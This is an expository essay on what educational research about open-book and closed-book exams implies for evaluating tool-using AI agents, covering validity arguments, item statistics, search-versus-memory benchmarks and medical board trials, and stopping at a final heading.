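# What open-book assessment research teaches about evaluating tool-using AI

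## Open-book exams, agent evaluations and the idea of validity

In an open-book exam, candidates may consult some or all reference materials while they answer. Educational researchers have compared open-book exams with closed-book exams, in which candidates work from memory, since at least the early 1980s. Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, searched four databases up to June 2013 and kept 37 of the 4,192 studies they found. Thirty dealt with how well students performed, and only five with psychometrics and logistics, the category that includes how well an exam works as a measuring instrument.

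People who evaluate AI agents now face a similar design problem. An agent is an AI model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search or code execution. Evaluators set agents tasks, allow them some tools and withhold others, and draw conclusions from the score. How much they can learn from research on students depends on how similar the two kinds of test are.

### Exam formats

The exam formats differ in what candidates may consult and who watches them. This watching is called proctoring, whether a person does it in the room or a camera and software do it remotely.

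| Format | What candidates may consult | Who is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing but the exam paper | A proctor |
| Restricted open-book | A fixed set, such as a one-page crib sheet, one textbook or one database | Usually a proctor |
| Open-web | Anything on the internet | Sometimes a proctor, sometimes nobody |
| Take-home | Usually anything, over hours or days | Usually nobody |
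| Closed-book, unsupervised | Nothing, according to the rules | Nobody |

"Open-book" is a loose label. Walland (2025), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*, describes a range from textbooks and notes to free use of the internet. The study covers a narrow version, a Cambridge literature exam for students of about 16 in which some candidates have a clean copy of the play and others do not. The essay questions, marking criteria and time per question are the same for both groups. Even here the permitted book can vary, since some published editions contain notes or summaries. Walland suggests that much of the disagreement among earlier studies probably reflects differences in exam design and in what students were used to.

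Whether an exam is supervised matters separately from whether it is open-book. If nobody enforces a closed-book rule, some candidates may work from memory while others search the web, and this cheating casts doubt on what every score in the group means. Supervision also complicates research when a university replaces a supervised closed-book exam with an unsupervised open-web one, because both features change at once. If marks rise, the cause could be the resources, candidates helping each other, or both, and researchers can separate these causes only with a comparison that holds one feature fixed.

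### Anatomy of an agent evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the parts of an agent evaluation. Suppose the task is to find a company's third-quarter revenue.

1. The evaluator writes the task, which consists of the question and a criterion for success, here the correct figure.
2. An evaluation harness, the software that runs the whole test, starts a trial (one attempt at the task) and passes the question to the agent.
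3. Inside the agent, the model writes a tool call, for instance a search query. The scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and limits, runs the search and returns the results to the model.
4. The model uses those results to write its next call, perhaps to open a page or to run code that converts a currency. The loop goes on until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.
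5. The harness saves the transcript, the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.
6. A grader scores the trial. A short program can match a single figure against the reference answer. For a long report, evaluators use human experts or a second model with a scoring rubric.
7. The harness repeats all this over many tasks, often with several trials of each, and combines the scores.

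Some graders examine the transcript, and others examine the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves its environment in. This choice can change the score, because an agent may finish by writing "your flight has been booked" when the airline's database has no reservation.

Two features of this procedure have no close counterpart in exams. The first is that an agent evaluation tests the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic points out, so a better search tool can raise the score of an unchanged model. The second is that evaluators can give a model the same task many times, and its output varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³) and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (1 − 0.25³). To interpret a score, readers need to know which of these two probabilities it estimates.

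### Exam terms in AI research

AI researchers borrowed the vocabulary of exams some years before tool-using agents became common. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) modelled a dataset called OpenBookQA on open-book exams. It has 5,957 multiple-choice questions and a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts, which are generally not enough to answer the questions on their own. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. The book states that metal conducts heat, but the solver has to know that steel is a metal. People scored close to 92%. A model given both the book's fact and the question writer's note of the missing knowledge scored 76%. The match with a real open-book exam was imperfect, because when Mihaylov and colleagues checked 100 questions, about a fifth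 did not really need the book's fact.

Two years later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the companion term, "closed-book question answering", in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They gave a language model only the question, so it had to answer from its parameters, the numerical weights set by training. They compared the model to a student who must memorise everything before the test, and systems that retrieve text from an outside source to a student taking an open-book exam. On one set of questions drawn from web searches, their best closed-book model scored 42.8%, against 42.4% for the best retrieval system they listed. On another set, it scored 35.2%, against 41.5% for retrieval.

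Both terms are still in use. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the accuracy of small language models with and without a supplied passage. It likens a passage from the model's training data that happens to contain the answer to a textbook, and the passage the question was written from to an answer booklet. On the dataset where the comparison was possible, the models did better with the answer booklet.

The terms "closed-book" and "open-book" changed meaning as they moved from exams to AI evaluation. "Closed-book" is a rule that a student may break, but for a language model without tools it only describes the input, so the model does not need supervision. "Open-book" often means that the experimenter gives the model a passage containing the answer, which few examiners would do. An agent with web search is closer to a candidate in an open-web exam, who has to find the relevant page among many that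 no examiner chose.

### Validity as an argument

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook produced jointly by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. So no test is simply valid or invalid. Samuel Messick made this central to his account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), arguing that validity is a property of what the scores mean, which depends on the people who respond and the setting as well as on the questions.

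A test's construct is what it is meant to measure, such as knowledge of anatomy or skill at mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe a construct directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models and draws the usual conclusion that if several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another, and less strongly with scores for other abilities.

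Messick describes two ways a test can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. A pure recall exam would do this if it were meant to measure clinical judgement. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ because of something other than the construct. This can make a test too hard, as when long and difficult wording lowers poor readers' marks on a test of subject knowledge. It can also make a test too easy, as in Messick's examples of a reading test whose passage some candidates already know and a sight-reading test in which a musician gets a piece he has practised. An exam question meant to measure reasoning has the same defect if its answer is the first result of a web search.

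Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but be a proper part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Skill in searching can likewise be either contamination or part of the construct, which is why people dispute what open-book scores measure.

Michael Kane, another theorist of measurement, recast validation as checking an argument. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) summarizes his approach, the tester first states the reasoning that leads from the score to the intended conclusion, then evaluates whether that reasoning holds. Kane expected the argument to be highly plausible on the available evidence, not proven. *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* (2025), an article from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), applies this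 to the supervised closed-book exam. Such an exam makes it very plausible that the enrolled student wrote the answers from memory or by guessing. It provides much weaker evidence about the student's broader understanding or ability to apply it.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a proposal for rating the maturity of AI agents, lists the four inferences in Kane's argument as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Each can fail in an agent evaluation.

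Scoring is the step that turns what the agent did into a mark. Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and found that only 62% were real errors. The rest were correct but worded differently, correct but missing from the answer key, or responses to questions with no definite answer. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a task in which it found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

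Generalisation is the inference from an agent's observed score to the score it would get on other tasks of the same kind, or on another run. Few benchmark developers report the information readers need to judge this inference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

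Extrapolation is the inference from performance on a test to performance outside it. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It forbids calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions keeps those numbers even though the calculator ban no longer matters, and a model's score on it does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

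The decision inference goes from the conclusion to an action, such as admitting a student or deploying an agent, and depends on every inference before it. Kane held that strong evidence for one part of the argument does not make up for weakness in another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds a difficulty typical of AI. Separate teams often produce the evidence for separate inferences, and someone joins the pieces later, so the conclusion of one well-supported step may not be what the next step assumes. *AgentStripes* states that it offers evidence for only parts of scoring and generalisation. Many benchmarks come with less evidence than that. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

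### Items, difficulty, discrimination and reliability

An item is a single scored question or task. The statistics that examiners use to judge items are simple enough to work out on a small invented exam, in which six candidates answer four questions and 1 stands for a correct answer.

| Candidate | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
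| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Difficulty** | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% | |
| **Discrimination** | none | 0.34 | 0.58 | −0.13 | |

The definitions here come from the University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors. Difficulty is the percentage of candidates who answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier item. Discrimination is the correlation between success on the item and the total score on all the other items. The guide rates values above 0.30 as good and values below 0.10 as poor. Q1 cannot separate strong candidates from weak ones because everyone answers it correctly. Q4 has negative discrimination because B and E, who got it right, did slightly worse on the rest of the exam than the others. An examiner who saw a negative value would check the answer key.

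Reliability is the consistency of the scores, or how far candidates would keep their relative positions on a similar test. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when candidates who do well on one item tend to do well on the others. For k items, alpha is k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances/variance of total scores). Here it is 4/3 × (1 − 0.694/0.917), or 0.32. According to University of Washington guidance, 0.70 to 0.80 is good for a classroom test. Without Q4, alpha would be 0.62. The standard error of measurement, which expresses the same uncertainty in marks, is about 0.8, so the one-mark gap between D and C is weak evidence that D is the better student.

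These figures describe how an item performed with a particular group under particular conditions. They could differ for other candidates, or for the same candidates with a textbook. They also don't establish validity, because they come only from comparing the items with each other, and four items that all measured reading speed could agree very well.

### When a finding carries over

To judge whether a result about students applies to agents, researchers first need to identify what causes it in students and then ask whether agents share that cause. Depending on the answer, the finding carries over, carries over with changes, or does not carry over. The fact that both groups took a test called "open-book" is not enough to show that it applies.

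Findings with arithmetical causes carry over directly. For example, an item that everyone answers correctly cannot rank students or models. A finding that depended on handwriting speed would not carry over, because agents do not write by hand. The middle verdict covers cases where the mechanism is the same but its source is different. Difficult wording lowers the marks of students who know the subject but read poorly. A current model may have little trouble with the wording but still lose marks for a reason unrelated to the construct. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format that can itself be hard for models, and Anthropic describes tasks that agents failed because the tests relied on a file location that the instructions never gave.

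Similar scores are weak evidence of a similar cause. A student and an agent may both gain ten points from web access, the student because she had forgotten a formula and the agent because the relevant document appeared after its training ended. Messick thought that directly studying how people arrive at their answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence, and suggested having candidates think aloud during trial runs. This is easier with agents because the transcript of every trial contains each query and each page the agent retrieved.

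## What a score earned with resources is evidence of

A nursing student sits an exam that allows web search and gives the right dose of a drug. The examiner sees the same mark whether she already knew the dose, found it on a hospital's page after rejecting two unreliable pages, or remembered it roughly and searched only for the exact figure.

A score earned with resources can bear on three constructs:

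- unaided knowledge, which is what the test taker can do with no resources;
- search skill, which is how well the test taker finds information and judges whether to trust it;
- joint performance, which is what the test taker and the tools achieve together.

The score directly measures only how well the test-taker performs with the resources. An examiner who wants to infer unaided knowledge or search skill needs a further test, or an argument for why the score reflects that ability.

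### Person-plus

Educational psychologists have studied joint performance as a subject in its own right. In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) contrasted the "person-solo", who thinks without outside help, with the "person-plus", who is considered together with surrounding notes, tools and people. He gives the example of a student with well-organised notes on medieval history. Most theories of learning hold that she has learned only what is in her head, whereas the person-plus view holds that some of what she has learned is in her notebook.

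Perkins then proposed the "equivalent access hypothesis", which holds that thinking depends on what knowledge is available, how it is represented, how easily the thinker can retrieve it and what the thinker can build from it. On this view, it does not matter in itself whether the knowledge is inside or outside the skull. Perkins claimed only that a notebook and a good memory should be compared by function, not that they work equally well.

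Perkins himself allowed an exception to the hypothesis, which gives examiners a reason to test some knowledge without the notebook. He argued that a discipline's "higher-order" knowledge, such as its strategies for solving problems and its standards of justification, should mostly stay in the person, because people need it almost continuously and in many different places, and because it is stable and compact enough to remember. Knowledge that people need less often, such as a formula that an engineer checks once a month, can stay in a book.

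He also rejected what he called the "fingertip effect", the belief that people automatically make good use of a support once they have it. Students with word processors mostly used them to correct spelling and make small stylistic changes, while experienced writers used them to restructure their text. Candidates with identical resources can differ in joint performance because some use the resources better.

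*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes the effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from the effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. One can be positive while the other is negative. *The generative paradox* (2026) describes a field experiment in which unrestricted access to generative AI improved students' assisted performance in mathematics but lowered their unaided performance soon afterwards. An AI tutor with built-in limits, designed with input from teachers, largely avoided the loss. In the study reported in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), by contrast, ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. These gains were larger for students who had asked the AI to explain concepts than for those who had it write for them. An examiner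 who knows only that AI raised assisted scores therefore cannot tell whether unaided scores rose or fell.

Salomon later warned against taking the joint view too far. In a 1993 chapter, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, he agreed that nobody can credit a joint product, such as a diagnosis a doctor reaches with an expert system, to one partner alone. But he objected to theories that left out the individual, because each partner brings abilities to the partnership and can improve between collaborations.

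For agents, the lasting effects of a tool are mostly absent. Using a search engine during a test does not change the model's parameters, so its effects last only if the scaffold stores memories between tasks or the developer later trains the model on the transcripts. The fingertip effect has a counterpart in agents, because a model may use a search tool badly.

### Cognitive offloading

When candidates can choose whether to use a resource, their scores also depend on that choice. Dawson (2020), in *Cognitive Offloading and Assessment*, draws on research into "cognitive offloading", the use of a physical action, such as writing a note, to reduce the mental demands of a task. People do this readily, even when it brings little benefit. In one experiment, many participants wrote down two letters of the alphabet that they had to remember for a few moments.

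Psychologists study offloading by comparing people who must offload, people who are not allowed to, and people who can choose. A closed-book exam forbids offloading, while an open-web exam lets candidates choose. A candidate who looks up a formula in an open-web exam may not know it, or may know it and prefer to check. The number of lookups is therefore weak evidence of what a candidate doesn't know.

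Asking candidates what they would have known without help is a poor substitute. Dawson describes nine experiments in which people who had searched for information overestimated their competence with it. *The generative paradox* cites a similar result from two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants in total. AI assistance made the participants' answers more accurate, but they substantially overestimated how well they had done.

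Dawson compares an assessment that leaves the choice of tools open to a driving test that lets candidates bring an automatic or a manual car and then certifies that they can change gears. He proposes stating which tools each learning outcome assumes. He would also let students offload a skill to a tool once they have shown they can do it unaided, as children learn their times tables before they use calculators. The experiments behind these proposals mostly concern memory or short laboratory tasks, as Dawson acknowledges, so they provide little evidence about how students use tools in a long assignment.

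### The authenticity argument

In 2015, Mark Dawe, the head of the British exam board OCR, said that students should be able to use Google in school exams. Chris McGovern of the Campaign for Real Education called the idea "nonsense" and said that exams have to test what children carry in their heads. Palermos and Pritchard (2015) recount the exchange in *To Google, or Not to Google, During Exams*, and think few people would deny that exams are about knowledge and understanding. Dawe and McGovern disagreed over whether an exam can test these when candidates can look things up.

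Many supporters of open-book exams rely on an argument from authenticity:

1. People consult resources when they work.
2. A test should resemble the work for which it prepares people.
3. So a test that allows resources is more valid than one that forbids them.

Premise 1 is true of a great deal of work. Perkins describes an engineer designing a bridge with tables of material strengths, building regulations and computer-aided design software. The premise is less true of work that people must do immediately or without reference material. Dawson suggests asking, for each outcome, whether graduates must perform it quickly and correctly every time without help. Even where the premise holds, it justifies allowing more help than most exams do. The engineer also consults colleagues, which open-book exams usually forbid. Premise 1 is partly a forecast, because working practices change. In later slides,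 Dawson (2025) argues for "future-authentic" assessment, which represents the likely future of a discipline as well as its present.

Premise 2 depends on the purpose of the test. If an employer wants to predict how well someone will do a job, resemblance to the job is a strong advantage. A test halfway through a degree may instead check whether students are ready for the next course, which may assume skills that professionals hand over to software. A test can also resemble work in some ways but not others. An exam with web access may still consist of short, unrelated questions that nobody would meet at work. Likewise, giving an agent a search tool does not make an artificial benchmark question realistic, and fewer than 10% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks.

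Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the questions also require resources in the way that the work does. This added condition is the most serious objection to the argument, since an exam can allow a book that its questions hardly require. Walland's literature exam is a useful case because the questions and marking criteria are the same whether or not candidates have the play. Four assessors examined 17 essays from each condition, all on what makes Iago fascinating in *Othello*. The open-book essays contained on average 1.9 more references to the text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect, but the exam board intends both versions to test the same knowledge and skills. Walland notes, however, that the closed-book version could reward memorising long quotations if markers value them.

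The same permission would matter far more for other questions. A question asking who kills Roderigo tests memory if students don't have the play, and the ability to look things up if they do. If examiners respond by replacing it with a question about an unfamiliar scene, the new question changes the construct again. A construct may also change unintentionally, as the American Board of Family Medicine has acknowledged could happen with its own exam.

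A test taken with resources is better evidence than a closed-book test of how well a candidate performs with resources under similar conditions, provided that its questions resemble the work. It is worse evidence of what the candidate knows unaided. Cambridge Assessment's *How to address cognitive offloading in assessment* applies similar reasoning to AI tools. Candidates probably should not use a tool that can take over the whole skill being tested, but they probably should use one that takes over only routine work and lets them show what they can do.

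### Tests of searching itself

Some tests are designed to measure search skill, which they could not do if they banned the internet. Assessments of critical online reasoning give students a live internet connection and have them judge unfamiliar claims and sources. Researchers at Stanford University wrote some of the best-known tasks. In one, students watch a video that appears to show electoral fraud in the United States and decide whether it is strong evidence. They can learn from a short search that the footage comes from Russia. In another, they judge whether a website about climate change is reliable, and a strong answer requires leaving the site to find out who is behind it.

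In a test like this, unaided knowledge adds construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't reflect the skill being tested. A student who already knows who funds the website can give a good answer without any skill in checking sources. Test writers can reduce the problem by choosing obscure material, or by recording which pages students open and scoring how they reached their judgement.

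For agents, evaluators can also separate finding evidence from using it. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer-science research. Each agent starts from one paper and has to follow citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer. It can search titles and abstracts, list a paper's references and read individual sections, within limits on text, turns and tool calls. The search space averages 311 papers.

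Park and colleagues report overall accuracy and two other rates. "Paper recall" is the share of questions on which the agent opened at least one section of every paper it needed. The "conversion rate" is the share of those questions that it answered correctly, or P(correct | papers found). The two rates below are for questions that need two papers, while accuracy is for the whole test.

| Model | Found both papers | Correct when it found both | Accuracy, all questions |
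|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.1% | 86.1% | 64.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 55.3% | 46.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 89.1% | 76.6% |

Gemma and MiniMax found the papers about equally often, but Gemma was far better at answering from them. The two Claude models had almost the same accuracy, although Opus found both papers much more often. A developer who saw only the accuracy column would not know whether to improve how a model finds papers or how it answers from them.

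An agent can open the right paper at the wrong section. Opus's 77.7% falls to 63.9% on a stricter measure that requires it to open a section containing the evidence. The conversion rate covers different questions for each model, since each found a different set of papers, and a model that found papers only for the easier questions could look better than it is. Park and colleagues therefore compare each pair of models on questions where both found the papers, and rank one above the other only where the difference is clear. Even on those questions, an agent may have known or guessed the answer without using what it read.

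### What agents know before they search

Bean and colleagues recommend checking for this kind of problem directly. If a benchmark requires general knowledge but is not meant to measure it, its developers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. The recommendation comes from a review that started with 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024. Keyword filtering and screening reduced these to 445, which 29 experts reviewed. Of these, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, and 61.2% treated it as a combination of several abilities, which Bean and colleagues advise measuring separately.

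Bean and colleagues also found a small open-book problem in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions. Its developers wanted to measure reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator to keep arithmetic errors from lowering its score. The calculator was not part of the benchmark, so other teams could report scores earned without one. Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the scoring so that every model is tested under the same conditions.

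The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its end date excludes much of the recent work on search agents. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested how well such agents can answer questions without searching. It focused mainly on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are meant to be hard to find on the web. The researchers removed every tool and gave each model four attempts at each question. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. Across six models and four benchmarks, the figure ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with an average of 38.9%. A correct answer without tools does not prove that the question was in the model's training data, because broad knowledge can be enough to work out the answer.

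In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the web with a fixed library and removed every document that supported a correct answer, leaving only useless or misleading pages to search. On average, the models correctly answered 26.1% of questions in at least one of four attempts without tools, but only 6.2% with this search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents form guesses from memory, use search mainly to confirm them, and perform poorly when they can't find confirmation. But the instructions may explain part of the fall. Without tools, the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain, while the standard instructions for search were to investigate rigorously across several sources. An agent following those instructions might abandon a correct guess that it couldn't support.

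The transcripts fit the researchers' explanation better. In every model they examined, more than half of the search queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. The agents also showed a version of the fingertip effect: when a search returned a document supporting the answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

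The researchers wrote 335 new questions to measure search ability with less help from memory. Each depends on at least one fact published within the previous 90 days, taken from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities. They excluded widely reported events. Separate reviewers checked that each question had a single answer, that earlier sources could not supply the recent fact, and that none of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

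Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, all 11 models did worse than on BrowseComp, as the following selection shows. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures, which counted success in at least one of four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | *LiveBrowseComp* | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
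| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall of 25 to 40 points, but the falls in its results range from 13.8 to 35.8. The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of all 11 models but came sixth on the new questions, ahead of GLM 5.1. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which also uses older facts, was 0.87. BrowseComp therefore still predicts the new ranking fairly well overall, but it predicts the positions of some models poorly. The four closed-source models took the top four places on the new test, and most of the changes in rank were below them.

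Scores could have fallen because the new questions were harder. To check this, the researchers had people who had not written the questions attempt both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times, which makes a general difference in difficulty unlikely. But memory may not explain the whole fall, because every agent used the same search service, which may cover obscure recent pages less well than older ones.

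### Two agents that swap places

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator gives two agents the same 100 questions, once without search and once with it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without search | 60 | 35 |
| Correct with search | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong without search, right with it | 16 | 47 |
| Right without search, wrong with it | 6 | 2 |
| Correct with search, out of the 32 questions both missed without it | 12 | 23 |

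The scores without search are evidence that A knows more about this material. They would matter to someone who wanted to run a model on a device with no internet connection or could not afford a search for every query. They are not evidence of how well either agent would do with a search engine.

The scores with search are evidence that B does better on questions like these with this search tool and scaffold. A company that plans to deploy the agents in the same way can reasonably choose B. If it used a different search tool, it would need to test the agents again.

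B gained 45 points from search and A gained 10, but A had fewer questions left to get right, so neither pair of scores establishes that B is the better searcher. The last row is a fairer comparison because it covers only questions that neither agent answered from memory. B solved 23 of those 32 and A solved 12. This supports a conclusion about search skill, although 32 questions are few and the evaluator should repeat both conditions to see how much the results vary. With search, A also missed six questions that it had answered correctly without it. Its transcripts might show whether misleading pages were the cause.

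### Rerunning the same agent without tools

An evaluator can get a result with tools and a result without them for each question, by starting the same model again with the same parameters and no record of the first attempt. An examiner could not fill in this table for students, because a student who has taken an exam with the internet remembers the questions and may have looked up the answers afterwards, so a second attempt without it would not be a fair comparison. Examiners have to compare different students or write a second set of questions, and either choice adds differences unrelated to the resources.

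*REDSearcher* (2026) treats the gap between an agent's scores with and without tools as a better sign of search skill than the final score. Without tools, the search agent it introduces scored lowest of those compared, and it improved substantially with them. The gap is informative, but it favours agents that know little, because an agent cannot gain on a question it already answers correctly. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that search raised MiniMax M2.5's score on BrowseComp from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 20.4% to 69.8%. DeepSeek gained 49.4 points to MiniMax's 28.5, but its advantage is smaller when the gains are measured as a share of the points still available, at 62% to 51%.

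Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of search, because the researchers turned off DeepSeek V4 Pro's extended reasoning in the test without tools. If it reasoned at length while searching, part of its gain came from the reasoning. To isolate the effect of search, evaluators have to keep everything else the same, including the reasoning settings, the number of attempts and the instructions about guessing. They also have to allow for luck. On a test with four options per question, like *AgentHop*, an agent that guesses on every question will get about a quarter of them right.

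Many agent tasks make no sense without tools. An agent cannot book a flight without the booking system or repair a program without the code. Evaluators can still see how scores change when they remove one tool at a time or put different models in the same scaffold.

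## How access to resources changes the difficulty and discrimination of questions

Two American medical boards have measured how individual exam questions perform when physicians may look things up. At the American Board of Internal Medicine, questions separated strong physicians from weak ones slightly better when a reference work was available. At the American Board of Family Medicine, some questions became much easier and others harder, so their difficulty without references was a poor guide to their difficulty with them.

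### The internal medicine trial

ABIM certifies specialists in internal medicine and re-examines them during their careers. Some had complained that a closed-book exam did not reflect how they work. *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that randomly assigned 825 physicians to a closed-book or an open-book exam, with either the typical time or 15 extra minutes. The open-book groups could use only UpToDate, an online medical reference.

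Everyone answered the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60. Kuehn (2017), reporting for the medical news site Medscape, gives the time limits as 2 hours and 2 hours 15 minutes. These limits must apply to each module, because answering all 120 questions at the average closed-book pace takes 2 hours 38 minutes, which is longer than either limit.

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Mean discrimination (95% interval) | 0.34 (0.32 to 0.35) | 0.39 (0.37 to 0.41) |
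| Mean seconds per question (95% interval) | 79.2 (78.5 to 79.9) | 110.3 (109.2 to 111.4) |

Physicians with access to UpToDate opened it on 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *'Open-book' format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017).

Lipner and colleagues calculated discrimination with item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a test taker's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. Their figures are therefore probably not on the same scale as item-total correlations, for which 0.30 is good according to the University of Washington guide. In these models, the information a question provides about candidates near its difficulty usually rises with the square of its discrimination. The increase from 0.34 closed-book to 0.39 open-book would then mean about 32% more information per question, so 91 open-book questions would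 measure about as precisely as 120 closed-book ones. But the 91 questions would take 167 minutes and the 120 questions 158, so the open-book exam was no more informative per minute. This is a rough estimate because it treats every question as average.

The review *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* asks whether open-book exams discriminate better because of the references or because examiners write more demanding questions for them. More demanding questions cannot explain the ABIM result, because every group answered the same questions. Kuehn reports that more skilled physicians gained more from UpToDate than less skilled ones, which would raise discrimination. This is probably because a physician who already suspects the right diagnosis knows what to look up and can judge whether the entry fits the patient.

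Lipner and colleagues also found one strong dimension in the answers and concluded that the exam measured the same thing with or without the resource. ABIM (2017) said that the exam had not become solely a test of information retrieval. The single dimension is weaker evidence for this than it may appear, because each physician took the exam only one way, and a mixture of medical knowledge and skill with UpToDate could also produce one dominant dimension.

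An older study, *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance*, provides more direct evidence by correlating open-book and closed-book scores on a pediatrics exam. Among practicing pediatricians, the correlation was high and the average scores did not differ significantly. Among medical students, the correlation was positive but low, and the open-book average was significantly higher. Access to books therefore changed the students' ranking much more than the pediatricians'.

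*Does allowing access to electronic differential diagnosis support threaten the reliability* (Sibbald, Pugh and colleagues, 2023) also found that the effect of access depended on experience. The study gave 40 diagnosis questions to 50 first-year and 50 final-year medical students, and a random half of each year could use Isabel, a program that suggests possible diagnoses. Students with Isabel averaged 44% and those without it 36%. With Isabel, discrimination rose among the final-year students but fell among the first-years. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because each group had about 25 students, but the changes are a reason not to expect the ABIM result with every group of candidates.

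The ABIM trial has its own limits. The physicians were volunteers, and the exam did not count towards their certification, so they may have tried less hard than usual. Lipner and colleagues tested only one resource. Three of the four authors worked for ABIM, which was planning to allow resources in its exams, and the publisher of UpToDate was a potential supplier.

### The family medicine study

The family medicine board offers physicians two ways to keep their certification. In the one-day exam, they have 95 minutes for each section of 75 questions, or about 76 seconds per question, and may not use any resources. In the longitudinal assessment, which began in 2019, the board sends them up to 25 questions a quarter and allows five minutes for each. They may use books, journals and internet searches but may not ask other people.

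In *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale*, O'Neill, Stelter and Wang compared the difficulty of 298 questions in the two versions, using answers from 11,497 physicians who had chosen the longitudinal assessment. They found that 128 questions (43%) became easier, 60 (20%) became harder and 110 (37%) did not change significantly. The correlation between the old and new difficulties was 0.56, so the old figures accounted for only about 31% of the variation in the new ones. The share of unchanged questions may be too high. Questions with thousands of earlier responses showed significant changes more often, probably because the board could measure their difficulty more precisely.

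Two physicians on the board's staff reviewed the 188 questions that had changed. Someone with a search engine could look up nearly all the questions that had become easier within two or three minutes, often by typing in diagnostic keywords from the question. The reviewers had more trouble explaining why the others had become harder. Most of these described complicated patients, and searching for an answer meant combining several findings, running one search after another and doing more reading than five minutes allowed. These explanations are plausible, but the reviewers knew whether each question had become easier or harder, and they did not examine the unchanged questions, some of which may contain just as many keywords.

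The time limit and the permitted resources changed together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The physicians also differed between the two versions. But spreading an exam over several years is unlikely to explain the result. In Rasch Measurement Transactions (2025), Chadha, Deutz and Muckle compared a one-day exam for nurse anesthetists with a longitudinal version. Both forbid outside resources and allow about a minute per question. Across 782 questions, difficulty in the two formats correlated at 0.96.

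### The Rasch model

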